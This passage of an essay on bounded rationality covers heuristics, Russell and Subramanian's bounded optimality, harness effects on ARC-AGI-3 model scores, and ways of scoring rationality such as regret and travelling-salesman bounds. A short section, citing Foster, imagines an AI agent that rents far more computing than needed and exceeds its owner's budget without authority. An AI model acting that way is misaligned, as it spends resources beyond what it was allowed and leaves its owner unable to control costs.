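Marwala held that a rational machine should use all the available information, despite his warning about adding variables to a model. He extended that warning to people, who process variables less effectively as they consider more of them. He concluded that the number of variables to use is a subjective choice, and that rationality is therefore subjective too. This conclusion doesn't follow, because we can often test which number of variables gives the best predictions on new cases.

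Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people and machines can sometimes predict better by ignoring information, even when it takes no effort to get or use. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more people, you start with the cue that has been most reliable in the past, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, you pick that city and stop. If both or neither have one, you go on to the next most reliable cue.

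Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with two other methods on 20 data sets. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them equal weight. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases it was right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used 7.7.

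Their explanation is that prediction error has several sources:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the randomness that no method can predict. Suppose one weather model always predicts 3 degrees too high, while another is right on average but predicts 4 degrees too high or too low, depending on its sample. Leaving noise aside, the first has a squared error of 3² = 9 and the second 4² = 16, so the biased model is better.

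Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves always fitted the samples better. But a fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, predicted other days best, because the more complex ones followed chance variations in the sample. Take-the-best avoids some of this kind of error by ignoring how the cues relate to one another.

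According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this formula applies when errors are squared. When a prediction is scored as either right or wrong, as in the city task, bias and variance combine differently, but the general point about fitting chance variations still holds.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reply that ignoring information is never the best solution. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to extreme cases of Bayesian inference, in which the agent's prior assumptions are so strong that they override much of the data. Tallying in effect assumes that all cues matter equally, regardless of the data. They then tested models on the same 20 data sets, varying the strength of this assumption. Models between tallying and regression did best on every data set. In one task, predicting house prices, take-the-best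 beat ordinary regression when both learned from 20 cases but lost when they learned from 100.

A weak gauge shows how both sides can be right. If Nadia always followed a gauge that was right 55% of the time, she would expect €55, but if she ignored it, she would expect €60, so trusting it too much is worse than ignoring it. If she weighed its readings correctly against what she already knew, she would replace the pump every time and also expect €60. Good's theorem implies that an agent that weighs information correctly never expects to do worse than one that ignores it.

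The reply by Parpart and colleagues depends on having suitable prior assumptions, and real agents often don't know which assumptions suit their problem. If such an agent also has little data, a simple rule may be the best method available. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that their rules don't work everywhere. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a version that accounted for the relations between cues.

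These results undermine the assumption that a machine must predict better because it uses more variables. They don't give people a clear advantage over machines, though, since a machine can also run take-the-best. It also isn't certain that people commonly use such rules. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that most people do.

### When failing to look is a fault

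Suppose Nadia had a gauge in her van, free to use, and didn't bother to fetch it. Replacing the pump was still the right choice given what she knew, but she should have checked the gauge first. Judging her by her evidence therefore includes judging whether she should have looked for more, as well as what she did afterwards. Under Pettigrew's rule for free evidence, you may always take it, and you must take it if you think it might show that your planned choice isn't the best one. When gathering evidence takes time, money or effort, failing to gather it is a fault if the expected gain outweighs them.

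We have to estimate that gain from what the agent knew before looking. If Nadia thought there was a 10% chance that a colleague had left a gauge in the van, searching would be worth 10% of €20, or €2. She should search if it takes €1 worth of effort but not if it takes €5 worth. If she had no reason to think there was a gauge, she wasn't at fault for not searching, even if there was one under her seat. Making these estimates also takes computation, so this standard may still be too strict for a real agent.

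For a machine, the line between searching for evidence and using it can be unclear. Suppose a program has a million repair manuals in storage and fails to find the page about the boiler it is working on. If we count everything in storage as its evidence, it used its evidence badly. If we count only the pages it retrieved, it may have used its evidence perfectly but searched badly, and we will miss that mistake unless we also examine the search.

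An agent with more access to information also has more chances to be at fault for not looking. Suppose a weather forecast is worth €5 both to a delivery program and to a hiker in the mountains. The program can check it with almost no effort, so it should. The hiker would have to walk for an hour to get a phone signal, so she may be right not to check.

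## Allowing for the computation an agent can do

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to work out what to do. A chess player sees the whole board and knows the rules, so in principle she could deduce the best move, but neither she nor any computer can search every line to the end of the game. If we call her irrational for missing the best move, we have to say the same of every machine. But we could hardly criticise anyone if we excused every mistake that more thinking would have prevented.

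### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard between these extremes. They compared four standards, and their main example was tournament chess, where each player has limited time to think and loses when it runs out.

Perfect rationality does not allow for the time that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian claimed that no program could be perfectly rational in a chess tournament, because a player's clock runs while the player calculates.

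Calculative rationality only requires the agent to eventually find the act that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end meets this standard, even though it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time before making its first move. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI researchers had mostly designed programs to this standard and then used shortcuts to speed them up.

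Metalevel rationality takes account of the time thinking takes. For each decision, the agent must find the best combination of a calculation and the act it leads to. With three minutes for a move in a game, it would run whichever search finds the best move in that time. But choosing between searches is also a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem. Simple rules can help, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a program looks, but nothing guarantees that these rules are the best available.

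An agent is bounded-optimal if its program scores at least as well, on average over the situations it will face, as any other program its machine could run. A real machine can always meet this standard. For example, some chess program must be the best that a given computer can run, even if nobody knows which.

### Deciding how much to think

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". If ten more minutes of thought would improve a decision by €5 on average, and those minutes are worth €8, a type II agent decides now.

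Russell and Subramanian found this hard to make precise. On their reading, Good's agent has to choose the best of all the ways it could think about a particular decision. In chess, that might be a search that looks at the winning move first and then stops. But to know this was the right search, the agent would already have to know the winning move. Good suggested a fairly simple way for a chess program to choose what to search, but it was far from optimal. An agent that judges each decision separately could not justify using it, because there is usually a better search for any given move. Russell and Subramanian allowed that Good might have been thinking of the design of agents in general, which would bring his idea close to bounded optimality.

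Choosing how to think also seems to require thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could use an online calculator or spend an afternoon with an adviser. She has to choose between them, but she also has to decide whether to make that choice quickly or carefully, and so on without end. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life we always stop somewhere, and asks what makes it rational to stop.

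One answer is that the stakes shrink at each step. If choosing wrongly between the calculator and the adviser would cost her at most €50, she should spend less than €50 worth of time on that choice, and even less on deciding how to make it. But she first has to estimate the €50, which also takes some thinking.

Economists have tried to solve the problem mathematically. Some add levels to the decision until a further level makes no difference, then look for the best option in the resulting problem. Others prove that, above a certain level, further deliberation always leads to the same act, so the agent may as well do it now. Thorstad replies that people don't face decisions like these. Each extra level takes much more effort to think through and soon brings little benefit.

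Bounded optimality avoids the regress for the agent, because an agent can run a good program without working out that the program is good. Someone who always stops comparing pension plans after an hour may be following an excellent rule, even if she never worked out that an hour was right. The program's designer still has to decide how long to spend looking for a better program, but can do that work in advance and spread the time over many decisions. A week spent improving a program that will make a million decisions comes to less than a second per decision.

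This separation between designing and acting no longer holds when an agent rewrites its own program while it acts. Russell and Subramanian recognised that such an agent might never settle on a best program and would have to keep replacing programs as they became obsolete.

### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's definitions start from what an agent does. An agent function gives an action for every possible history of observations:

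$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

Here $\mathbf{O}^t$ is the set of possible observation histories up to any given time, and $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of actions, which includes doing nothing while still thinking.

The architecture, $M$, is the machine that runs the agent's program. At each moment it takes the program, the contents of its memory and the latest observation, and produces an action and new memory contents. $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the agent function that results from running program $l$ on it. The feasible set contains every agent function that some program can produce on this machine:

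$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \}$$

Suppose a robot goalkeeper has half a second to dive after a penalty kick. A full analysis of the kicker's movements picks the correct side 95% of the time but takes 0.8 seconds. A quick analysis takes 0.3 seconds and is right 70% of the time. One agent function is to dive after half a second to the side the full analysis would pick, which would be right 95% of the time. This function is computable, because a computer could eventually work out which side that was, but it isn't feasible, because this robot can't do so in time. If the robot can only run these two programs, the quick one is bounded-optimal.

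To compare programs, we need a performance measure $U$ that scores whole histories of what happens. The value of a program is its average score over the set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ it might face, each weighted by its probability:

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

where "effects" is the history that results when the agent acts in environment $E$. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value:

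$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality is defined the same way, except that the best is chosen from all agent functions, feasible or not. For the goalkeeper, perfect rationality would require 95% and bounded optimality 70%.

### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

A mail-sorting machine has to put each letter into a bin before the next one arrives. Russell and Subramanian imagine three procedures it could use to read the address. They give each a running time and a quality, which is the average reward for acting on its answer. The quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds with a quality of 0.5, and the careful one takes 7 seconds with a quality of 0.7.

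If the machine knows that it has exactly 6 seconds, it should run the medium procedure, because that is the best one that finishes in time. If it has no deadline but each second of delay lowers the result's value by 0.05, it should run the careful procedure, which is worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the medium procedure and 0.1 for the quick one.

Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The machine runs procedures one after another, and when the letter arrives it uses the best answer it has so far. If it has none, it scores nothing. A program's value is then

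$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i) \right] Q_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time at which the $i$th procedure finishes, $P(t)$ is the probability that the deadline comes by time $t$, and $Q_i$ is the quality of the best answer so far. After the last procedure, we set $P(T_{m+1})$ to 1.

If the machine runs the quick procedure and then the medium one, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds. The deadline has a 50% chance of coming between those times and a 30% chance of coming later, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the careful procedure at the end doesn't change the score, because it wouldn't finish until 14 seconds.

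Only this 0.25 comes from Russell and Subramanian's paper. The other figures below come from applying their formula to the original machine and to an imagined one that runs everything twice as fast.

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then careful | 0.21 | 0.455 |
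| Medium, then careful | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Quick, medium, careful | 0.25 | 0.435 |

Suppose the owner of the faster machine keeps the old program, which runs the quick procedure and then the medium one. The program now scores 0.375, more than any program can score on the original machine. But the faster machine could score 0.455, so it achieves only 82% of what it could. The slower machine achieves 100% with the same program, so it makes better use of its computing power despite scoring lower.

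Better software can raise performance without new hardware. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine.

Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two views of how ideal and bounded standards relate. On the first, they are compatible ways of assessing the same agent, so we can say both that the slower machine's program is the best it can run and that the program falls far short of the ideal. On the second, they are rival accounts of what rationality is, so only one of these facts determines how rational the machine is.

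### Programs that only need a faster machine

Under strict bounded optimality, a program can fail because another runs slightly faster. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, for programs that are "basically along the right lines". A program meets it if some fixed increase in the machine's speed or memory would make it do at least as well as any program does on the original machine. One version of the definition compares average scores, and another compares the worst scores in all sufficiently complex environments.

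On the original mail sorter, the careful procedure alone scores 0.21, below the best possible score of 0.25. On a machine 10% faster, it would finish in about 6.4 seconds and score slightly more than 0.25, so it passes the test for averages. The quick procedure alone fails because it can never score more than 0.2, however fast the machine is. The test shows whether the program or the hardware is the main problem, but this isn't much use if the required increase in speed is enormous.

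The looser standard also allows one program to suit many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian build it by running, one after another, the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Nothing finishes in 1 second, so the sorter runs the quick procedure twice and then the careful one. Extra speed can make up for not knowing the deadline. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program does at least as well as the best program on the original machine, whatever the pattern of deadlines, provided something signals when the deadline arrives. With the deadlines in the example, the combined program would score about 0.55 on the faster machine, and the best program for that machine would score about 0.58.

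### Good programs and bad choices

A good program can still produce bad choices. Thorstad imagines someone who satisfices when booking a hotel room for a conference. She books the first hotel that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars, and serves breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes her reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. If someone showed her both, she would probably change her mind.

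The economist Frank Knight thought that in such cases "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Her booking is rational by Simon's procedural standard, so this paradox doesn't arise. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) went further, saying that the notion of a rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems". He thought we can only ask which program would do best on average.

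Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Thorstad thinks relying on quick answers may be a rational policy, since checking everything would take too much effort, but he still wants to call the reasoning and the answer in this case irrational. He therefore assesses them separately from the policy, an approach he calls level separation.

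Suppose someone answers 100 such questions quickly and gets five wrong. Each mistake costs her €1, and checking an answer takes 20 cents' worth of effort. Checking them all would cost €20 and save at most €5, so she is right not to check. The five answers are still wrong, and another agent could get the same five wrong because of a program it could easily improve. To compare the two agents, we need to record both the mistakes and the programs that led to them, so Thorstad's approach seems more useful than Russell's here.

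### What counts as the machine

Bounded optimality depends on what we count as part of the machine, which is fairly clear for a mail sorter but much less clear for a language model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

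The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the difference. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the second harness.

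OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. In long games, the model also lost access to its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

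If Astra's machine is the model together with the standard harness, then its poor memory is part of the machine, and 62.7% could be close to the best this machine can do. If the machine is the computer that runs the model, the harness is part of the program, and the standard harness was a poor choice. It also used more resources, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

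ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

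We also have to decide what counts as a person's machine. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code. If a person's machine is only her brain, this is a fair test of how well she uses it. If it includes the notebook and computer she normally works with, the test took away part of her machine. What we include also affects the cost. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, which is about 19,000 times the 0.067 cents it estimated for the electricity to power a brain for that long.

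It can also be hard to separate a person's machine from her program. Suppose a chess player keeps overlooking backward moves by knights. If a few lessons cure this, the fault was in her program, because her brain could run a better one. If years of training make no difference, the fault may be a limit of her machine. But learning also changes the brain, so the two can't be fully separated. For a language model, the numbers that training adjusts are part of the machine if we ask how best to prompt the model, and part of the program if we ask how best to use the chips.

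This allowance can excuse almost any mistake. If we count the chess player's blind spot as a hardware limit, she may be bounded-optimal despite it. Russell observed in 2017 that many researchers were reinterpreting people's apparent irrationality in this way. He added that "if you make enough assumptions" you can show that people's mistakes come from a well-designed program on limited hardware. Such an explanation needs evidence of the limits other than the mistakes themselves.

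### Limits of the standard

Even when we agree on the machine, we learn little about how good an agent is from knowing that it is bounded-optimal. If a mail sorter has room only for the quick procedure, it scores 0.16 and is bounded-optimal, because it can't do anything else. A machine that can run only one program is always bounded-optimal, however bad the program. The standard can therefore show that no other program would do better on a simple machine, but not that the simple machine is better than a sophisticated one.

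Which program is best also depends on the environment. If letters always arrived between 7 and 10 seconds apart, the original mail sorter should run the careful procedure, which would score 0.7. The program that runs the quick and then the medium procedure would score only 0.5. It would no longer be one of the best programs, although neither it nor the machine had changed. A judge who chooses the environments can therefore influence whether a person or a machine seems to use its resources well.

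In most cases, nobody can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, which could hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. They had not found the best one. They did find efficient methods for simple machines like the mail sorter. With 40 networks, there are about a trillion possible sequences even if the machine always runs the worse networks first, but their method builds the best sequence without trying them all.

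They also proved that a machine can learn a nearly optimal program of this kind. Suppose each procedure it learns has a quality within 0.01 of the best for its running time, and it estimates that quality to within 0.005. Then the program it builds scores within 0.01 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.02 of the best possible score. But they admitted that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many more kinds of program to consider.

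Russell defended the standard in 2017 as a goal that at least has a solution, whereas maximising utility is impossible even in chess. Researchers can begin with very restricted machines and environments, where they can find the best program, then move on to less restricted ones. He also recommended metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about and when to stop. In his version, the agent does whichever calculation it expects to improve its decision fastest.

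Suppose a chess player thinks one move gives her a 60% chance of winning. Another move looks slightly worse, but after a minute's study she might find that it gives her a 70% chance or only a 40% chance, which she considers equally likely. Half the time she would switch and gain 10 percentage points, so the study is worth 5 points on average. She should do it if using the minute would lower her chance of winning by less than that. Russell's example of a waste of time is working out how to beat a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make. He reported that choosing calculations by their estimated value controlled a program's search of chess-like games very well. This method doesn't guarantee the best program, though, because estimating the value of a calculation also takes time.

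We can show that an agent falls short of the standard by finding a single better program for the same machine, even if we don't know the best one. If the harness counts as part of the program, Astra's score of 99.9% shows that the version in the standard harness was at least 37 percentage points below what was possible. Proving that an agent is doing as well as it can is much harder, because there may be a better program that nobody has found.

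### Agents that can get more computing power

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed machine. But Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that AI agents now decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on a task. For example, an agent that monitors a company's computers may rent more of them when it detects a problem, so its computing power depends partly on its own choices.

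Suppose the original mail sorter can rent the faster machine for one letter at a price of 0.1. The best program on the faster machine scores 0.455, or 0.355 after the rent. If the sorter stays on its own hardware, it scores at most 0.25. Even if it makes the best use of that hardware, calling it bounded-optimal would hide its mistake of passing up a gain of 0.105.

Renting the faster machine also takes time. If the switch takes 1 second, during which the sorter can do nothing else, the best program on the faster machine scores 0.385, or 0.285 after subtracting the rent, so renting is still worthwhile. If the switch takes 2 seconds, the best score after the rent is 0.215, and the sorter should stay on its current machine.

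Russell and Subramanian's definitions can cover this case if we treat renting as one of the sorter's actions and subtract the price from its score. The machine is then the original hardware, and the best program rents when the gain in score is greater than the price. This works less well for an agent with a large budget and access to a data centre, because its original hardware hardly limits it. The main limits are how much it can spend and how quickly it can get what it buys.

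The agent may also be spending someone else's money. Foster distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has authority to do, and warns that the owner may learn what the agent's actions cost only after it has exceeded its budget. Renting a thousand computers to sort one letter slightly better can look like an improvement if the score omits the owner's bill, but it is a waste once the bill is included.

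People make such choices too, often long before they need the result. Suppose a shopkeeper turned down a free course in bookkeeping last year and now takes all evening to do her accounts. She may be working as efficiently as her current skills allow, but turning down the course may still have been a mistake.

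## Putting a number on rationality

Tsang thought it would help economists to be able to say that "agent A is 86% bounded rational", but he noted that they had no agreed definition that would let them do so. Researchers have proposed several scores, and the same person can rank above a machine on one score and below it on another.

### Accuracy times achievement

Marwala (2018), in *Can rationality be measured?*, divides a decision into two parts. A model, which can be a brain or a program, predicts what will happen, and an optimisation procedure uses those predictions to pick an act. He scores the model by its expected accuracy and the procedure by how much of the best possible utility it achieves, then multiplies the two:

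$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \frac{U_{\text{achieved}}}{U_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose a delivery program predicts traffic correctly 90% of the time and finds a plan worth 60 when the best plan is worth 80. Its score is 0.9 × 60/80 = 0.675.

The ratio in this formula isn't well defined, because utility has no natural zero. If we add 100 to every utility, the program's choices stay the same, but the ratio rises from 60/80 = 0.75 to 160/180 = 0.89. When utilities are negative, worse choices get higher ratios. Suppose a merchant wants only to spend as little as possible, so we set his utility at minus the cost of his route. If the cheapest route costs £1,000, a £1,050 route scores 1.05 and a £1,300 route scores 1.3, although the perfectly rational choice scores only 1.

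Multiplying by accuracy can also count one error twice. Nadia, the boiler mechanic without a gauge, always predicts that the pump is at fault and is right 60% of the time. She earns €60 on average but would earn €100 if she always replaced the faulty part. Her accuracy and her ratio are both 0.6, so Marwala's formula gives her 0.36. Both are low because she can't see inside the boiler. If we instead compare her €60 with the best she could earn on her evidence, the ratio becomes 1 and her score becomes 0.6. That removes the double counting, but she still loses points for ignorance even though she reasoned perfectly.

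Some prediction errors don't affect the choice. A route planner that overestimates every journey by ten minutes never predicts an arrival time correctly, but it always picks the fastest route. High accuracy can also be misleading. If there is one fire a year, a smoke alarm that never rings is right on 364 days out of 365, but it misses the fire.

### Measuring from a baseline

We can repair the ratio by measuring both utilities from a baseline, such as what an agent would get on average by choosing at random:

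$$\text{score} = \frac{U_{\text{achieved}} - U_{\text{baseline}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If choosing at random gives a utility of 20, the delivery program scores (60 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.67. If we add 100 to every utility, it still scores (160 − 120)/(180 − 120) = 0.67. Multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the score either.

But the score depends on which baseline we choose. If the firm would otherwise reuse yesterday's plan, worth 50, the program scores only (60 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.33. Random choice isn't a neutral baseline, because adding bad options that the program ignores raises its score, as it did when we measured from the worst option.

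Changing the baseline can change who ranks first when scores are averaged over several tasks, though not on a single task. Suppose a machine gets 90 on one task and 60 on another, a person gets 70 and 75, and the maximum on each is 100. With a baseline of 0 on both tasks, the machine averages 0.75 and the person 0.725. But if random choice gets 50 on the second task and that becomes its baseline, the machine scores only 0.2 there and the person 0.5, so the person leads on average, 0.6 to 0.55.

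*Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational*, an online essay, compares people with an agent that acts at random and an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning. The second agent could work out cures for diseases from physics and a few research articles, and become rich and admired. On a scale between the two, people are barely above random. But if walking to a door takes twenty actions, with two options each time, a random agent would get there about once in a million attempts, so a person who walks to the door has picked out a tiny share of the possible outcomes.

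The essay measures this second kind of success in bits, where each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Suppose a prospector can dig at one of 1,024 sites. One has gold worth €1,000,000, seven have coins worth €1,000 each, and the rest have nothing. If she finds coins, her site is among the best 8, so she scores 7 bits, compared with 10 for the gold. Her score in bits is high because so few sites are as good. But her baseline-relative score, which is based on expected utility, is only about 0.00002, because the coins are worth little more than the €983 or so that digging at random would earn on average.

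A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can be rational beyond their means. The reply was that the phrase "within the limits of their intelligence" can be used to excuse any error. Bounded optimality has the same problem when we are free to decide what counts as the machine.

### Regret

Regret is the utility of the best available choice minus the utility of the choice made, so it needs no baseline. The delivery program's regret is 80 − 60 = 20, and adding 100 to every utility leaves it at 20. But multiplying every utility by 10 raises it to 200, so we can compare regrets only in a common unit, such as euros lost.

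Regret also depends on whether we judge by the evidence or by the facts. Nadia's regret is zero judged by her evidence but averages €40 a job judged by the facts, because she loses €100 whenever the valve is at fault.

An agent's total regret depends on how long we watch it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes two agents that can earn up to 1 unit of reward per round. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. The second earns 0.2 a round while it explores for 80 rounds, then earns 1 in every round after that. Compared with an agent that earns 1 from the start, the first agent's regret keeps growing by 0.1 a round, while the second's stops at 64, so the second agent has the lower total only after about 640 rounds.

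| Rounds | First agent's regret | Second agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 64 |
| 640 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 64 |

A test that stops before round 640 favours the first agent, and a longer one favours the second.

### Proving how good the best option is

All these scores except bits compare the agent with the best option, so someone has to know what the best option is. Marwala thought this was possible only for convex problems, such as finding the lowest point of a smooth bowl, where a point lower than everything near it must be the lowest of all. He concluded that rationality can be computed for convex problems but is subjective for non-convex ones, which resemble his landscape with many hills.

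The travelling-salesman problem is not convex, since there is no route halfway between two routes. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route in very large cases and proved that no shorter one exists. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a round trip of just over 178 days. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, which is too many for the researchers to have checked one at a time.

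They used the cutting-plane method. As a small example, suppose there are three towns on each side of a mountain. Driving between two towns on the same side takes 1 hour, and crossing the mountain takes 10. Every tour uses two roads at each town. The fastest set of roads that meets this condition is a separate loop on each side, which takes 6 hours in total. The loops don't connect, so they aren't a tour, but they show that no tour can take less than 6 hours.

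A real tour must also cross the mountain at least twice. Adding this condition raises the minimum to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 hours. There is a tour that takes exactly 24 hours, so it must be the shortest, and we didn't have to list the 60 possible tours. In large problems, the method also lets the computer count a road as partly used. That makes the loosened problem convex, so the computer can solve it exactly. Marwala was right that convex problems are easier, but we can also learn about non-convex problems by solving convex ones.

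A bound on the optimum shows how far an agent's answer can be from it, even when the optimum itself is unknown. Nobody has proved which tour is shortest in the World TSP, a travelling-salesman problem that spans the globe. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a lower bound of 7,512,218,268 on its length, so the best tour found by the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun is at most 0.0471% too long. An older record tour, with a length of 7,518,425,642, is at most 0.083% too long.

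Small percentages like these can make an agent seem more rational than it is. The merchant who pays £1,050 instead of £1,000 spends 5% more than the minimum. But if £900 of this goes on hotels that he would need on any route, he spends £150 on the part he controls when he could spend £100, which is 50% more than necessary.

Proving that a choice is optimal can also take far more computation than the proof is worth to the agent. According to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, the researchers had the Korean tour, and strong reasons to think it nearly optimal, about two months before they finished proving that no tour is better. The proof didn't shorten the walk. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues used 250 years of computer time for an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs. A walker who wanted only a short route would have been foolish to use that much, but a judge needs the proof to know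 that the walker's regret is zero.

The method doesn't work for some problems, even when every distance is known. In *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (2023), three test problems with 100,000 or more points were still unsolved. A problem with 100,000 points has about 5 billion possible links between pairs. The researchers ruled out all but about 2.5 links per point in each of the three problems, but too many combinations remained to find the shortest tour.

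For many everyday decisions, we can't compute a useful bound. That would require a complete description of the options, a rule for scoring each one, and a loosened version of the problem whose answer is close to the real one. Someone choosing a career has none of these. A bound also applies only to the problem as stated. The Korean tour is the shortest according to estimated walking times, so another tour may be faster if a footbridge closes.

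### Scoring chess moves with a stronger player

In most chess positions, nobody can prove which move is best, but a program that plays much better than any person can give a good estimate. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used this idea in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). The program values each legal move in pawns. If the best move is worth 0.8 and the player chooses one worth 0.3, her estimated regret is 0.5 pawns.

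Regan and Haworth used such differences to model how players of different strengths choose moves. One number in their model describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and another describes how consistently she avoids larger mistakes. They found that these numbers correspond closely to players' official ratings, which depend only on the results of games. This is good evidence that the engine's values reflect real differences in playing strength.

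The benchmark is still calculated rather than proved, so a stronger engine may later show that the player's move was better. An engine that assumes strong replies can also penalise a good practical choice. Suppose the engine's top-ranked move gives a player a 55% chance of beating her opponent. Another move sets a trap that he has a 70% chance of falling into. She has a 90% chance of winning if he does and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The trap gives her a 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% chance of winning, yet the engine may count it as a mistake.

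When we use engine scores to compare people with machines, we judge both by the engine's own evaluation. An engine that always plays its first choice has zero regret by that measure, even if its evaluation is poor. In chess, we can check the evaluation by having engines play people, and the engines win. A hospital that scored its doctors by how often they agreed with a diagnostic program would need a similar check, such as patient outcomes.

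Engine scores also don't account for thinking time. A player with three minutes on her clock may choose as well as her brain allows and still lose a little value on every move, because the engine has the same information about the board but can examine millions of positions. The score measures her capability by how close her play comes to the engine's.

### Universal intelligence

A score on chess tells us nothing about how an agent would run a shop. Legg and Hutter wanted one number for all tasks, based on their definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

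$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

The remaining term sets each environment's weight in the score. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 5 bits long has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other adds 0.1 to its score. An agent that earns 0.2 in the simpler one and 1 in the other adds only about 0.056, even though its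 total reward is higher.

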